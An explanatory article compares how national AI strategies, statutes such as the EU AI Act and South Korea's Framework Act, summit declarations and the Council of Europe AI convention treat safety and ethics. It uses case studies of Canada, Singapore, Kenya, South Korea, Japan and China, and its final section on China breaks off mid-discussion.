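# Safety and ethics in national AI strategies, compared with international treaties

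## What national AI strategies, pledges and treaties are

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's goals, measures and principles for artificial intelligence. It is usually not law. Most accounts treat Canada's, launched in 2017, as the first. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) counted 95 countries with their own strategies by the end of 2025. Governments also make commitments on AI through statutes, international pledges and treaties. A pledge is a voluntary public commitment that no court can enforce. A treaty binds states to one another under international law, and so far only one treaty devoted to AI is open for ratification.

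All these documents contain provisions, meaning passages that commit someone to do or avoid something. Many provisions sound alike but have very different legal effects. Comparing them means asking when a domestic commitment binds whoever made it, and when it matches commitments made elsewhere. A commitment can do one without the other, since a country can enact a strict rule that no neighbour shares, and thirty countries can sign the same declaration without any of them having to carry it out.

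### One commitment in four forms

If a government wanted to commit to requiring developers to test powerful models before release, its drafters would need to word that commitment differently in each kind of document. The wordings in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern of real texts.

| Form | How the commitment would read | Who owes what | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
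| National strategy | "The government will build up a public institute that can test powerful models." | The government promises its citizens a programme. Developers owe nothing. | Criticism in parliament and the press |
| Statute | "Developers shall test powerful models before release and document the results." | Developers owe the state a test. | Fines or orders from a regulator |
| Summit declaration | "We affirm that developers have a responsibility to test powerful models before release." | Governments voice an expectation. Nobody owes a legal duty. | Loss of face |
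| Treaty | "Each party shall adopt measures that require developers to test powerful models before release." | Each state owes the other states a rule at home. | Whatever the treaty provides, from reports and talks to a court |

Canada's current strategy, *AI for All*, is an example of a national AI strategy. In the announcement of 4 June 2026, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the government promises to expand the capabilities of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, "to conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy*, puts the investment at $50 million and lists other measures, including a certification programme to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products. Because the promise is the government's, a developer that keeps its model away from the institute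 does not breach the strategy. If the money never arrives, voters and opposition parties can complain but would have a hard time suing.

The European Union's AI Act makes testing a legal duty for some AI companies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to affect the whole European market, to evaluate those models. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also document the tests and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies that break the Act's rules are subject to fines, as the think tank Carnegie Endowment noted in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

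Even this text is looser than the example commitment on timing, because the testing clause of Article 55 does not contain the words "before release". The timing comes from *Recital 114* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), which calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals, the explanatory preamble of an EU law, guide how courts read the articles but do not create duties by themselves.

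The best-known declarations come from the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU affirm that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed that tests of frontier models "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". China was not in that group. The statement specifies when to test, which Article 55 leaves to a recital, but its wording is weak, since tests "should" happen and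 governments "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in the capacity to run them.

Drafters of such documents choose their verbs carefully. In the text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published from the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments only "recognize" the particular responsibility of frontier developers and "note" a set of company commitments. The companies used stronger words. The UK government reported that sixteen of them promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, which the companies set themselves with input from governments and others.

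The Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Under Article 16, each party's measures against AI risks must require, "where appropriate", the "testing of artificial intelligence systems before making them available for first use". Each party is a state (or the EU) and has an obligation to the other parties to adopt a rule or some other measure in its own system. The treaty binds companies only through that measure. The words "where appropriate" also leave each party much discretion over which systems need testing.

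A state that neglects Article 16 would face fairly mild consequences. Every party must report on its activities to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they "shall seek a settlement" through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention does not provide for fines or have its own court. The consequences of a breach can be much harsher under a national or regional statute than under a treaty.

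### Hard law, soft law and ratification

Lawyers call legally binding rules "hard law" and non-binding guidance, principles and declarations "soft law". A statute or a treaty in force is hard law, while a summit declaration is normally soft law. Most strategies are also soft law, since they record what a government intends.

Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the basic rulebook on the subject, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". Governments often call a document a "declaration" to signal that they do not intend it to be binding, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, but the guide also gives exceptions. The 1984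 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began as a non-binding text, but some of its content may have become binding later as customary law, the rules that states come to accept through long practice.

Soft commitments can still change what people do. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give US government evaluators access to their models before public release, including versions with reduced safeguards, as JBizNews reported in *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. This is quite close to the example commitment, and it rests on agreements between a federal agency and individual companies. Such an arrangement may not last if one side loses interest. Hard law has an advantage here, since a state cannot drop a treaty duty merely because a new government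 finds it inconvenient. The preamble of the Vienna Convention describes the principle *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept", as universally recognised.

That principle protects a treaty only once the state has consented to be bound, and for most large treaties a signature does not amount to consent. The usual sequence, as the United Nations Treaty Collection describes it, runs as follows:

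1. Negotiators adopt a final text, and states sign it. A signature expresses willingness to continue. It also obliges the state, in good faith, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.
2. The state seeks approval at home, often from its parliament, and passes whatever legislation it needs to give the treaty effect.
3. The state ratifies, which is the formal act of agreeing to be bound.
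4. The treaty enters into force, commonly after a fixed number of ratifications. Some treaties add conditions, for instance that certain kinds of state must be among those that ratify.

A treaty can have many more signatories than ratifications. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and one ratification, by the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada had signed but not ratified it, and the database gave no date of entry into force.

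Canada, for example, has accepted some version of the testing commitment three times. It joined both Bletchley texts in 2023, signed the convention in February 2025 and published its strategy in June 2026. None of these requires developers in Canada to test anything.

The word "framework" in the convention's title also has a technical meaning. A framework convention sets general obligations and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements, often called protocols. In the standard example, from environmental law, states agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added specific duties on ozone-depleting substances in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The AI convention's preamble allows for further instruments of this kind.

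### Safety provisions and ethics provisions

A safety provision is meant to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of control of AI systems, for example by testing or incident reporting. It might require companies to check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. An ethics provision is meant to protect values such as privacy, fairness, transparency and human rights, for example by requiring a bank to explain why its software refused a loan.

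A single document often covers both safety and ethics. The Bletchley Declaration has a paragraph on fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, followed directly by one on frontier models and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the first of the strategy's six pillars covers privacy and online safety laws as well as "strong national AI safety capabilities". Online safety laws mostly deal with harmful content on the internet, so a provision that uses the word "safety" is not always a safety provision in the sense above.

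Testing can be a matter of safety or ethics, depending on what the testers look for. The Council of Europe's convention deals with risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so checking a recruitment program for discrimination would be a natural way to comply. The Bletchley statement on testing is about national security, the safety of the population and significant societal harms. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes public health, public security and fundamental rights, so one legal duty covers both safety and ethics. Two governments could therefore adopt the example commitment word for word and still expect developers to run different tests.

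### How strategies spread, and why the counts differ

China and Finland published national AI strategies in the same year as Canada. Most early adopters were technologically advanced states, and their strategies focused on research funding, talent and broad ethical commitments. Countries adopted strategies faster after 2019. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with strategies by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 strategies in preparation. The EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries also have regional strategies.

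More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Newer adopters include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. Richer countries are mostly revising their existing strategies, and the new versions give more weight to computing power, control over data and safety frameworks.

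Counts of national AI strategies vary. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which assesses AI policy country by country, counts 73 among the 135 countries it covers. Faveri and Bhasin counted 95, partly because they searched 205 states, including some outside the United Nations. The Index found strategies in a larger share of the countries it examined, 54% against 46%.

Definitions account for more of the disagreement. Faveri and Bhasin accept a document only if it deals strictly with AI and applies to the whole country. This excludes general digital strategies with a chapter on AI, as well as plans for one sector or one part of government, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal public service. A document that meets both tests qualifies even if it is called an "action plan" or a "policy framework". Other compilations use different criteria or are out of date.

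Faveri and Bhasin count documents rather than countries, so an updated strategy counts as an additional document. They analysed 74 documents in detail, after excluding those not in English or not publicly available, and these probably represent fewer than 74 countries. In their growth figures, they attribute only the total of 95 to their own dataset, so part of the rise since 2022 may reflect a change in who was counting.

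None of these totals measures what governments have done. Stanford HAI warns that its data, which build on work by the consultancy Oxford Insights, record publication and reflect "policy intent rather than actual progress".

### The bottom-up and top-down routes

Common international rules on AI could come about in two ways. In the bottom-up approach, each country sets its own commitments, and any international order develops from them. In the top-down approach, countries negotiate common obligations first and then carry them out at home.

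The bottom-up route is faster because a government can publish a strategy without agreement from other countries. It can also fit the measures to its own institutions. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment expected much of AI regulation to happen this way. It called negotiating and ratifying treaties "painstaking" and, for many AI issues, impossible in the short and medium term, so non-binding agreements would have to come first. It also gave the main reason for going beyond national rules, which is that borders do little to limit access to many AI models. If one country requires tests and another does not, people in the first may still use untested models.

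Convergence is the process by which the policies of different countries become more alike. Similarly strict rules are not proof of convergence, because their aims can differ. Both the EU and China had adopted binding rules on AI by 2024, but according to Carnegie, the EU wanted to protect individual rights, while China mainly wanted to control information.

All parties to a negotiated text share the same wording from the start. But negotiating takes time and usually leaves the text somewhat vague, because the wording has to suit every government involved. States that dislike the result can also stay out.

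Some arrangements combine the routes. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but it requires each party to write its own climate plan and renew it every five years. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention that September and ratified it in May 2026. On ratifying, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act.

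## What national strategies say about safety and ethics

Faveri and Bhasin found promises of ethical AI in 68 of the 74 national AI strategies they analysed. Only support for AI research was more common, appearing in 71. Far fewer governments made human rights a goal or planned new laws, which means many strategies promise ethical AI without a plan to legislate.

Faveri and Bhasin got these figures by first reading the documents to list recurring themes. They then reread every document, scored each theme 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent, and copied the supporting passages into a spreadsheet.

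They sorted the themes into goals, approaches and principles. Goals are what a government wants to achieve, such as becoming an AI leader. Approaches are the means it plans to use, such as funding laboratories, and principles are the standards it wants to uphold, such as privacy.

| Theme | Type | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
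| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Principles | Fewer than 35 |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Public consultations | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Some of the low figures look worse than they are. The codebook lists human rights as both a goal and a principle, and the 23 counts only the goal. A government could leave rights out of its goals and still promise to respect them when it uses AI. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security is rare because governments often deal with it in separate documents, such as Canada's defence industrial strategy. As for legislation, an EU member updating its strategy now has less need to plan its own AI law, because the AI Act applies there directly.

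Safety is harder to find in these results because the codebook has no main category for it. "Ensure Safety and Security" is a sub-theme of human-centred AI, "Safe and Responsible AI" is a sub-theme of ethical use, and another sub-theme combines "safety and ethical risks". A government that plans to test models for dangerous capabilities could get the same code as one that hopes for safe and responsible AI. The 68 therefore covers ethics provisions along with an unknown number of safety provisions. Faveri and Bhasin propose adding safety frameworks to the codebook in future.

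Excluding non-English strategies also affects the results. The paper reports 11 of these, but its appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as non-English. Six of the 20 are Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia. The researchers could not access the strategies of another ten countries, including Ghana and Croatia. Governments that publish in English are probably writing partly for foreign readers, which may raise the share that mention ethics.

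### What a yes-or-no code can measure

Suppose one strategy contains the sentence "We will use AI ethically," and another contains "By June 2027 the data protection authority will audit every AI system that decides welfare claims, and will suspend those that fail." Both strategies get a 1 for ethical use, so adding up the codes cannot show the difference between them.

A strategy sometimes receives a 1 for a passage that makes no promise. To illustrate their method, Faveri and Bhasin list the passages that earned Spain's 2024 strategy its code for research support. One of them reports that several Spanish universities "have created new courses" in AI, which is something the universities had already done.

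A strategy scores 1 for public consultations if it contains any promise to consult the public, however weak, and 0 if it contains none. Readers can therefore learn more about what governments have committed to from the low counts in the table than from the high ones.

The same data only weakly support claims about change over time. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that strategies have converged faster since 2020, mainly on economic and research aims. They based this on the total codes for each publication year, but 18 of the 74 documents date from 2019 and only five from 2022. A theme present in every strategy would have fallen from 18 mentions to five even if no government had changed its position. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this, and explain that percentages would also mislead when a year has only three documents.

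They also treat rare themes as signs of divergence, which seems wrong for the rarest ones. If almost no government promises a "collective debate" about AI, governments are alike in that respect.

### National strategies beside regional ones

Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with three regional ones, from the European Commission, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. The strategies of African Union members matched their regional strategy most closely. Only two of their national goals were missing from it, and the national and regional strategies both emphasise ethical use and data protection. The Nordic-Baltic strategy shares just five goals and about ten approaches with its members' strategies. They have ethics and democracy in common, but Faveri and Bhasin regard the regional strategy as more of a declaration of values than a working plan.

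In the EU, the Commission and the member states agree on economic leadership, skills and regulation, but they differ on social values. The Commission puts more weight on diversity and inclusion than most members do, while members include human rights and national security among their goals more often than the Commission does. The Commission's document dates from 2025, after almost all of the national strategies in the sample, so the overlap cannot come from members copying it.

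Similar national AI strategies are a poor sign of shared legal duties. Africa's strategies match more closely than any other region's, but Africa has no common AI statute. The EU has one, and its members' strategies still differ from the Commission's on values.

### How much attention ethics gets

Measuring how much of a document deals with a theme improves on yes-or-no codes. *How countries write their AI futures*, by Antoine and Chalmers, does this for the latest strategies of 56 countries, scoring each on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring does not rely on keywords, so two governments that use different vocabulary can still get similar scores.

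From these scores they built two measures. "Governance orientation" is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is the weight of practical themes, which include growth, innovation, public services and data. Growth and innovation count towards both measures, so the two are not fully independent. The authors then grouped countries by their scores on all eight themes:

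- The largest group leans towards ethics and regulation. It includes France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.
- A growth-oriented group includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Italy, Brazil and Bangladesh.
- China, India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore are in a group that stresses economic and public-sector themes, without a strong lean towards ethics and regulation.
- A small group, including Finland, Jamaica and the United Arab Emirates, deals only lightly with all eight themes.

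Antoine and Chalmers use this to argue against the common division of AI governance into American, European and Chinese models, and their groups do cut across those blocs. They also think the texts are a better guide to future regulation than the blocs, but their data cannot establish this. Denmark and Italy are in a different group from France and Germany, yet the same AI Act applies in all four.

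*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) examines the strategies of six Gulf countries for ten ethical principles. Its table lists eight of them in the United Arab Emirates' strategy, more than in any of the others. Antoine and Chalmers, however, place the country among those that deal lightly with ethics. The two studies may have used different documents, but a strategy can also easily list many principles and spend little space on each.

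All six Gulf strategies include privacy, while only three include robustness and safety. Albous and colleagues weighted each principle by the natural logarithm of 6 divided by the number of strategies that contain it, so privacy gets ln(6/6) = 0 and safety gets ln(6/3) ≈ 0.69. The weight therefore measures how rare a principle is among the strategies, not how much governments care about it. The Bahrain entries may be unreliable because the paper counts a Bahraini strategy among the six but elsewhere says the country lacks a comprehensive one.

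Emphasis on a topic doesn't show commitment, because a government can write ten pages on fairness without promising anything. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) comes closer to assessing commitment. It presents a method for mapping whether a strategy's objectives fit its instruments for carrying them out.

### Five questions to ask of a provision

The strength of a single provision depends on how it answers five questions:

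1. Who has to act?
2. What exactly must they do?
3. By when?
4. With what money?
5. What happens if they do not?

The invented sentence about welfare audits answers four of the five questions, leaving out only the budget. "We will use AI ethically" barely answers the first. Strategies usually do worst on the fifth question because they are not law, but a government could still promise something milder than a fine, such as a public progress report. The test measures how easily others can check a provision, not how much good it would do, so a trivial promise can do well if it is precise.

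Singapore's and Kenya's current strategies include safety and ethics provisions. The table shows how the questions apply to some of these provisions and, for comparison, to one of Singapore's business promises.

| Provision | Actor | Action | Deadline | Budget | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: AI law covering all sectors | The government | Assess the need | None | None | None |
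| Singapore: AI risks in sectors such as health and finance | No specific agency | "Deepen" risk management | None | None | None |
| Singapore: safety and security research | Public research centres, among others | Invest in research | 2030 for the research plan | Unspecified share of over S$1 billion | None |
| Singapore: business adoption of AI | National AI Impact Programme | Support 10,000 enterprises | Three years | None given | None |
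| Kenya: ethical oversight | Lead ministry for the whole strategy | "Embed" oversight | 2030, when the strategy ends | Whole strategy: Sh152 billion | None |

### Singapore

The Government of Singapore's *NAIS update*, published on 20 May 2026, revises a 2023 strategy. Most of the update's safety and ethics provisions are in one of its ten chapters, "Trusted Environment".

Much of that chapter describes past work, fairly precisely. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for AI risk in 2025. In 2026, the health ministry and the Health Sciences Authority updated their guidelines on AI in healthcare, and the government issued a governance framework for AI agents. In a testing programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, independent firms had tested 30 real applications across 14 sectors by May 2026.

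The promises for the future are vaguer. The government says it will "strengthen" testing and "deepen" risk management, but not which agency will do what by when. Its economic promises are easier to check. Besides the 10,000 enterprises, it plans to help 100,000 workers combine AI skills with their own professions over three years. The research money covers some safety work, because "responsible AI" is one of the new research centres' priorities, but the strategy gives no separate sum for it.

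The government promises to introduce a bill in parliament that would raise sustainability standards for data centres, but for AI it promises only to assess whether a general law is necessary.

The government says it is cautious because it has found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first, though it "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Another reason may be that it values trust largely because people who trust AI will use it. The factsheet *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), lists the chapter under "mainstreaming AI adoption", next to workforce training.

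The government's position may be shifting. In August 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was ready to put in safeguards against AI risks, according to CNA's *NDR 2026* (2026). Leow's *NDR 2026* (2026) reports from the same speech that shared rules for deploying AI agents were now "on the table". This falls short of a bill, but it is more specific than anything about legislation in the strategy from three months earlier.

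### Kenya

Kenya's strategy, launched in March 2025, gives ethics more prominence than Singapore's does. The OECD's policy database entry, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), lists "ethics, equity and inclusion" among the priority areas, alongside governance, data and talent. According to the University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), one of the strategy's objectives is to establish "a robust AI governance framework", and eight principles guide its implementation.

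The government also commits itself to "ethical oversight in AI deployment", in a sentence quoted in Newstrends' *Kenya unveils bold artificial intelligence strategy to lead Africa's tech future*. The sentence gives a goal without the steps towards it, and does not specify who would oversee whom or what an overseer could do about a harmful system.

In Bizcommunity's *Kenya launches national strategy for responsible AI development*, Ariana Issaias, a partner at the law firm Bowmans, describes Kenya's regulation of AI as fragmented, with several bodies working independently. Laws on data protection, cybercrime and consumer protection address some of the issues, but Issaias considers them insufficient for AI. A company that misuses personal data in Kenya may face consequences under the 2019 Data Protection Act rather than the strategy.

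Kenya's government also has not fully worked out how to pay for its strategy, which would cost Sh152 billion, or about $1.18 billion, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. That figure is an estimate of what the government needs, whereas Singapore's government has already committed its S$1 billion for research. Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy acknowledged in *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched* that foreign funders, including the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom, supported the drafting. That support does not pay for carrying out the strategy.

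These answers apply only to Kenya's headline commitments. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) also has separate tables for governance and for ethics, equity and inclusion, and individual measures in those tables may score better.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a government or company adopts ethical language without taking substantive action. Faveri and Bhasin warn that this can erode public trust. They see a risk of it in national strategies because 68 endorse ethical use, but much smaller numbers include human rights goals, public consultation or legislation.

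Albous and colleagues raise the same concern about the Gulf. They call the region's approach "soft regulation" because governments there encourage fairness, transparency and safety, while the EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. In 2024 the six Gulf states produced four AI governance documents, such as strategies and ethical guidelines, and added one AI-related provision to their laws. None of the six had joined the Council of Europe's AI convention either, but this is weak evidence because so few states anywhere have ratified it.

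Content analyses can show that national strategies include language on safety and ethics, but not whether governments act on it. A government may pass a strict law the year after publishing a vague strategy, or drop a detailed strategy after an election. Testing the charge that the language leads to nothing requires evidence from laws, budgets and enforcement.

Early ethical language, even when vague, may also be a useful first step that takes little effort. Once a government has endorsed fairness or privacy in writing, legislators can cite the text when they draft a bill, and journalists and opposition parties can compare it with what the government does. Ministers would find it awkward to argue later that the principle does not matter.

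Privacy law in the Gulf partly fits this account. The Emirates published a strategy in 2018 and a data protection law in 2021, and Saudi Arabia followed the same order in 2020 and 2023. But Qatar's data protection law dates from 2016, before any Gulf strategy, so Qatar's strategy endorsed a principle that was already law. Even in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the order does not show that the strategy caused the law. Both laws resemble the EU's data protection regulation, which may have had more influence.

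Principles and voluntary frameworks can also make legislation less likely, because a government under pressure to legislate can point to them as evidence that it has already acted. Singapore's voluntary frameworks may be a trial run for legislation or a substitute for it, and only the government's later decisions can show which.

The more specific a commitment is, the easier it is to check whether the government has kept it. A critic would struggle to show that a government had broken a promise of "ethical oversight", because almost any activity by a regulator would count. Singapore's promise to assess the need for a general AI law is modest and has no deadline, but a member of parliament can ask the minister whether the assessment has taken place and what it found.

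## How a promise in a strategy becomes a legal duty

Even a precise promise binds nobody outside the government that makes it. If a government publishes a promise like the invented one about welfare audits, a software supplier can still refuse to let the auditors in. The government must take several more steps to make access a legal duty, and the promise can fail at each one.

1. The government names an owner and provides a budget. If several ministries share the work, each can wait for the others, and an authority without money has a task but no auditors.
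2. It adopts a legal instrument. A statute can bind any company within its scope, but many bills die before parliament votes on them. An executive order, which a president issues without a vote, mainly directs the government's own agencies. Governments can also write requirements into purchasing contracts, technical standards or the conditions for a grant. Contracts and grants only reach organisations that want the money.
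3. It gives some body the power to enforce the rule, for instance by demanding documents and inspecting offices. That body may lack the technical staff to understand what it finds, or a minister may tell it to hold back.
4. It attaches a sanction. A fine does little if it costs less than compliance, or if the regulator can impose it only at the end of a long procedure.
5. It sets a date for review. Rules on AI age quickly, particularly those that define powerful models by how much computing power went into training them. A review can update such a rule, but it also gives companies that dislike the rule a chance to weaken it.

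Some governments reverse this order and first pass a statute that obliges them to write a strategy. South Korea, Japan, Canada, China and the United States have stalled or deliberately stopped at different points.

### South Korea

South Korea's 2019 national strategy promised "people-centred AI" alongside its economic goals. Turning that promise into law took five years. Legislators proposed a general AI law in 2021, but it stalled, and between June and November 2024 members of the National Assembly introduced 20 AI bills. A subcommittee merged them into one and the Assembly passed it that December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*.

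The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose clause pairs the protection of "human rights and dignity" with "strengthening national competitiveness", in the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The duties apply to developers and to companies that build products on other people's models. They also apply to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or users in Korea.

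- Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what it produces (Article 31).
- Companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (Article 32). A decree puts the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.
- Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loans, must manage its risks, explain its results and keep a human in charge of it (Article 34).

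A powerful model in a hospital could fall under both the safety duty and the high-impact duty, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. Companies only have to "endeavor" to carry out impact assessments on fundamental rights, but the law encourages these assessments by requiring government agencies to give priority to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI.

The ministry can inspect companies, demand data and order them to stop a practice that breaks the act. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $21,000), far less than under the EU's AI Act. Chambers, a legal publisher, lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a Korean representative, and ignoring a corrective order. Breaking the safety duty is not on the list, so if a developer skipped its risk assessment, the ministry could fine it only after investigating,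 establishing the breach, issuing an order and finding that the developer had disobeyed it. Even then, 30 million won is very little for a company that can afford to train a model covered by the safety duty. The order is probably the greater threat, since it can interrupt the company's business.

The ministry suspended even these powers to investigate and fine for at least a year from the day the act took effect, as Yoo (2026) reported for the news service MLex. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

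The act has still affected what companies do. By September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duty (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The queries suggest that these companies did not plan to ignore the act. They also show that the rules were still unclear eight months after the act took effect, as many companies did not know how to label AI output or whether their products counted as high-impact. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before launching a product in Korea.

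The suspension ends in January 2027 unless the government extends it. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension in December 2026 because the detailed criteria were still unsettled. Small companies and start-ups also said they were not ready. The employers' concern about the criteria is reasonable, but a government that waits for every criterion to be clear may never start enforcing the act.

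Work to revise the act has begun before its enforcement. A study group that the ministry ran for about eight months has drafted changes that would tidy up the act's terminology and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum (박, 2026, *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*). In November 2026 the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that the government should amend this act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security, which the act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

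### Japan

Japan's government wants to make the country, in translation, "the easiest in the world" in which to develop and use AI, an aim it repeated in the basic plan for AI that the cabinet adopted in December 2025. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, requires such a plan. The whole act has applied since September of that year.

Most of the act's duties fall on the government. The act set up a headquarters under the prime minister that includes all cabinet ministers, and requires it to draft the basic plan. The government must also prepare guidelines and look into cases where the misuse of AI has harmed people's rights. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the act provides no fine for those that refuse. Officials can give them guidance and advice, but have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy, copyright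 and crime, for anything stronger.

Legislators therefore deliberately left out the sanction. One argument for this is that officials can collect information and adjust their guidance without a new vote each time the technology changes. Another is that large Japanese companies often follow official advice anyway, although a foreign developer with a small office in Tokyo has less reason to do so.

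During 2026, a company that ignored its duties would have been treated about the same in Japan and South Korea, receiving advice rather than a fine. But the Korean ministry can start issuing fines as soon as it lifts its own suspension of them, while Japan's government would first have to ask parliament for the power to impose them.

### Canada

In June 2022 Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill, but it failed to pass. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of those systems, with fines for the worst offences of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of parliament had to debate the duty without knowing which companies it would apply to.

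The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when the prime minister had parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends the session, so the bill lapsed, as unfinished government bills do. The voluntary code that the government published in 2023 for companies that develop generative AI was meant to apply only until the statute was in place, but it remains in effect.

*AI for All*, the strategy of June 2026, did not fill the gap. In it, AI minister Evan Solomon wrote that "Canadians want safe, reliable, and sovereign AI". The strategy's economic goals are easy to check, and include up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031 and a rise in the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) noted on the day of its release that it has much less on how the government will protect Canadians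 from harm. *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (Global News, 2026) reported that Conservatives and independent experts found the 50-page document "very short on details". The experts' agreement counts for more, because an opposition party would probably have criticised any strategy.

The promise to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute has an owner and a budget, but no legal instrument. Canada's firmest AI rule is a Treasury Board directive that has required federal departments since 2019 to assess automated decision systems before using them. The directive does not cover private companies.

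Canada's new AI strategy covers ten years, according to Aldane (2026) in *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. Canadians will vote at least twice in that time, and any new government could replace the strategy.

### China

In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set dates for its safety and ethics promises. By 2025, it aimed to have initial "AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems" and the ability to assess and control the security of AI.

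The laws that followed cover particular uses of AI. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services in August 2023. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. A mandatory technical standard specifies how the labels must look and what information the files must carry, so it contains some of the requirements that a statute would contain elsewhere.

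The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content, led this work, and the results reflect its priorities. The generative AI rules require providers to respect privacy and avoid discrimination, but also to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company that develops a model only for its own research or internal use does not have to comply.

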